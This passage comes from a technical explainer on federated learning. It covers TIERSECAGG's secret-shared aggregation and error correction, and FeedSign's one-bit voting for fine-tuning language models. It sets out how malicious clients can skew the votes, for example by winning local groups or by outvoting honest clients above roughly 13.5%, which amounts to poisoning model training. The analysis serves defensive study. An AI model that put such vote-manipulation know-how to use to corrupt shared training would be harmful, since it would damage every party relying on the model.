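For $x = 3$, it gives 54 − 3 = 51, which wraps to 1, and for $x = -3$ it gives −51, which wraps to −1. In TIERSECAGG, the devices prepare shares of a random number $r$ and its powers in advance. During the round they reveal only $x - r$, which lets them compute shares of $x^3$ without revealing $x$.

TIERSECAGG also corrects wrong shares. If $n$ devices hold shares from a polynomial of degree $\delta$, the result survives $e$ wrong shares and $s$ missing ones as long as

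$$2e + s \le n - \delta - 1$$

With 25 devices and a polynomial of degree 12, the error correction tolerates six wrong shares, or four wrong and four missing. This protects the calculation but doesn't check the votes themselves. A malicious client can vote −1 in every entry and share those votes correctly, which leaves no errors to correct. A client could also correctly share a vote of −25, and stopping that would take a separate range check. Because the tally is hidden, the server can no longer see whether valid votes could produce the sum.

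The two-level structure also lets a minority of devices decide the outcome. Each local server takes the majority vote of its group, and a central server combines the group results. Suppose 25 devices form five groups of five, all weighted equally. Nine attackers can win three groups by 3 votes to 2 and decide the outcome, even if the other 16 devices disagree. In a single vote among all 25, they would need 13 attackers. Attackers who can't choose their groups will rarely be placed so well, but devices near the same local server often belong to the same organization, so attackers may end up grouped together.

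### One vote per step for large models

Language models have billions of parameters, so even one bit per parameter is a lot to send. In *FeedSign* (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2025), each client sends one bit per training step for the whole model. The server announces a random seed, from which every client generates the same random direction $z$. Each client measures whether a small move along $z$ raises or lowers the model's error on that client's data, and sends the result as its one-bit vote. All clients then move the model a fixed distance forwards or backwards along $z$, as the majority voted.

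For a language model with 13 billion parameters, this replaces an upload of 24 GB per step. The method needs many steps because each one covers a single random direction, but the clients need only enough memory to run the model. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned models with 11 million to 13 billion parameters and reached accuracy similar to that of ordinary methods.

In FeedSign, each client sends a single bit, so a malicious client can do little. In similar methods, clients send the measured slope as a full number and the server averages the slopes, so one client can distort the average by sending an enormous slope. FeedSign clearly outperformed such methods when Cai and colleagues tested them on ViT-large, an image model, with one malicious client among five.

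Several attackers together can still win the vote. If the noise in an honest client's gradient is four times as long as the true gradient, the client's vote along a random direction is right about 58% of the time. Attackers who know the true direction can then outvote the honest clients if they make up more than about 13.5% of all clients.

FeedSign's server reads the votes. If masks hid them, the system would again need a range check, but a much smaller one than for ordinary updates, because there is only one entry to check. At RoFL's 192 bytes per entry, 10,000 steps would take about 2 MB excluding the range proofs, less than half of what RoFL would need for one round of the small MNIST network.
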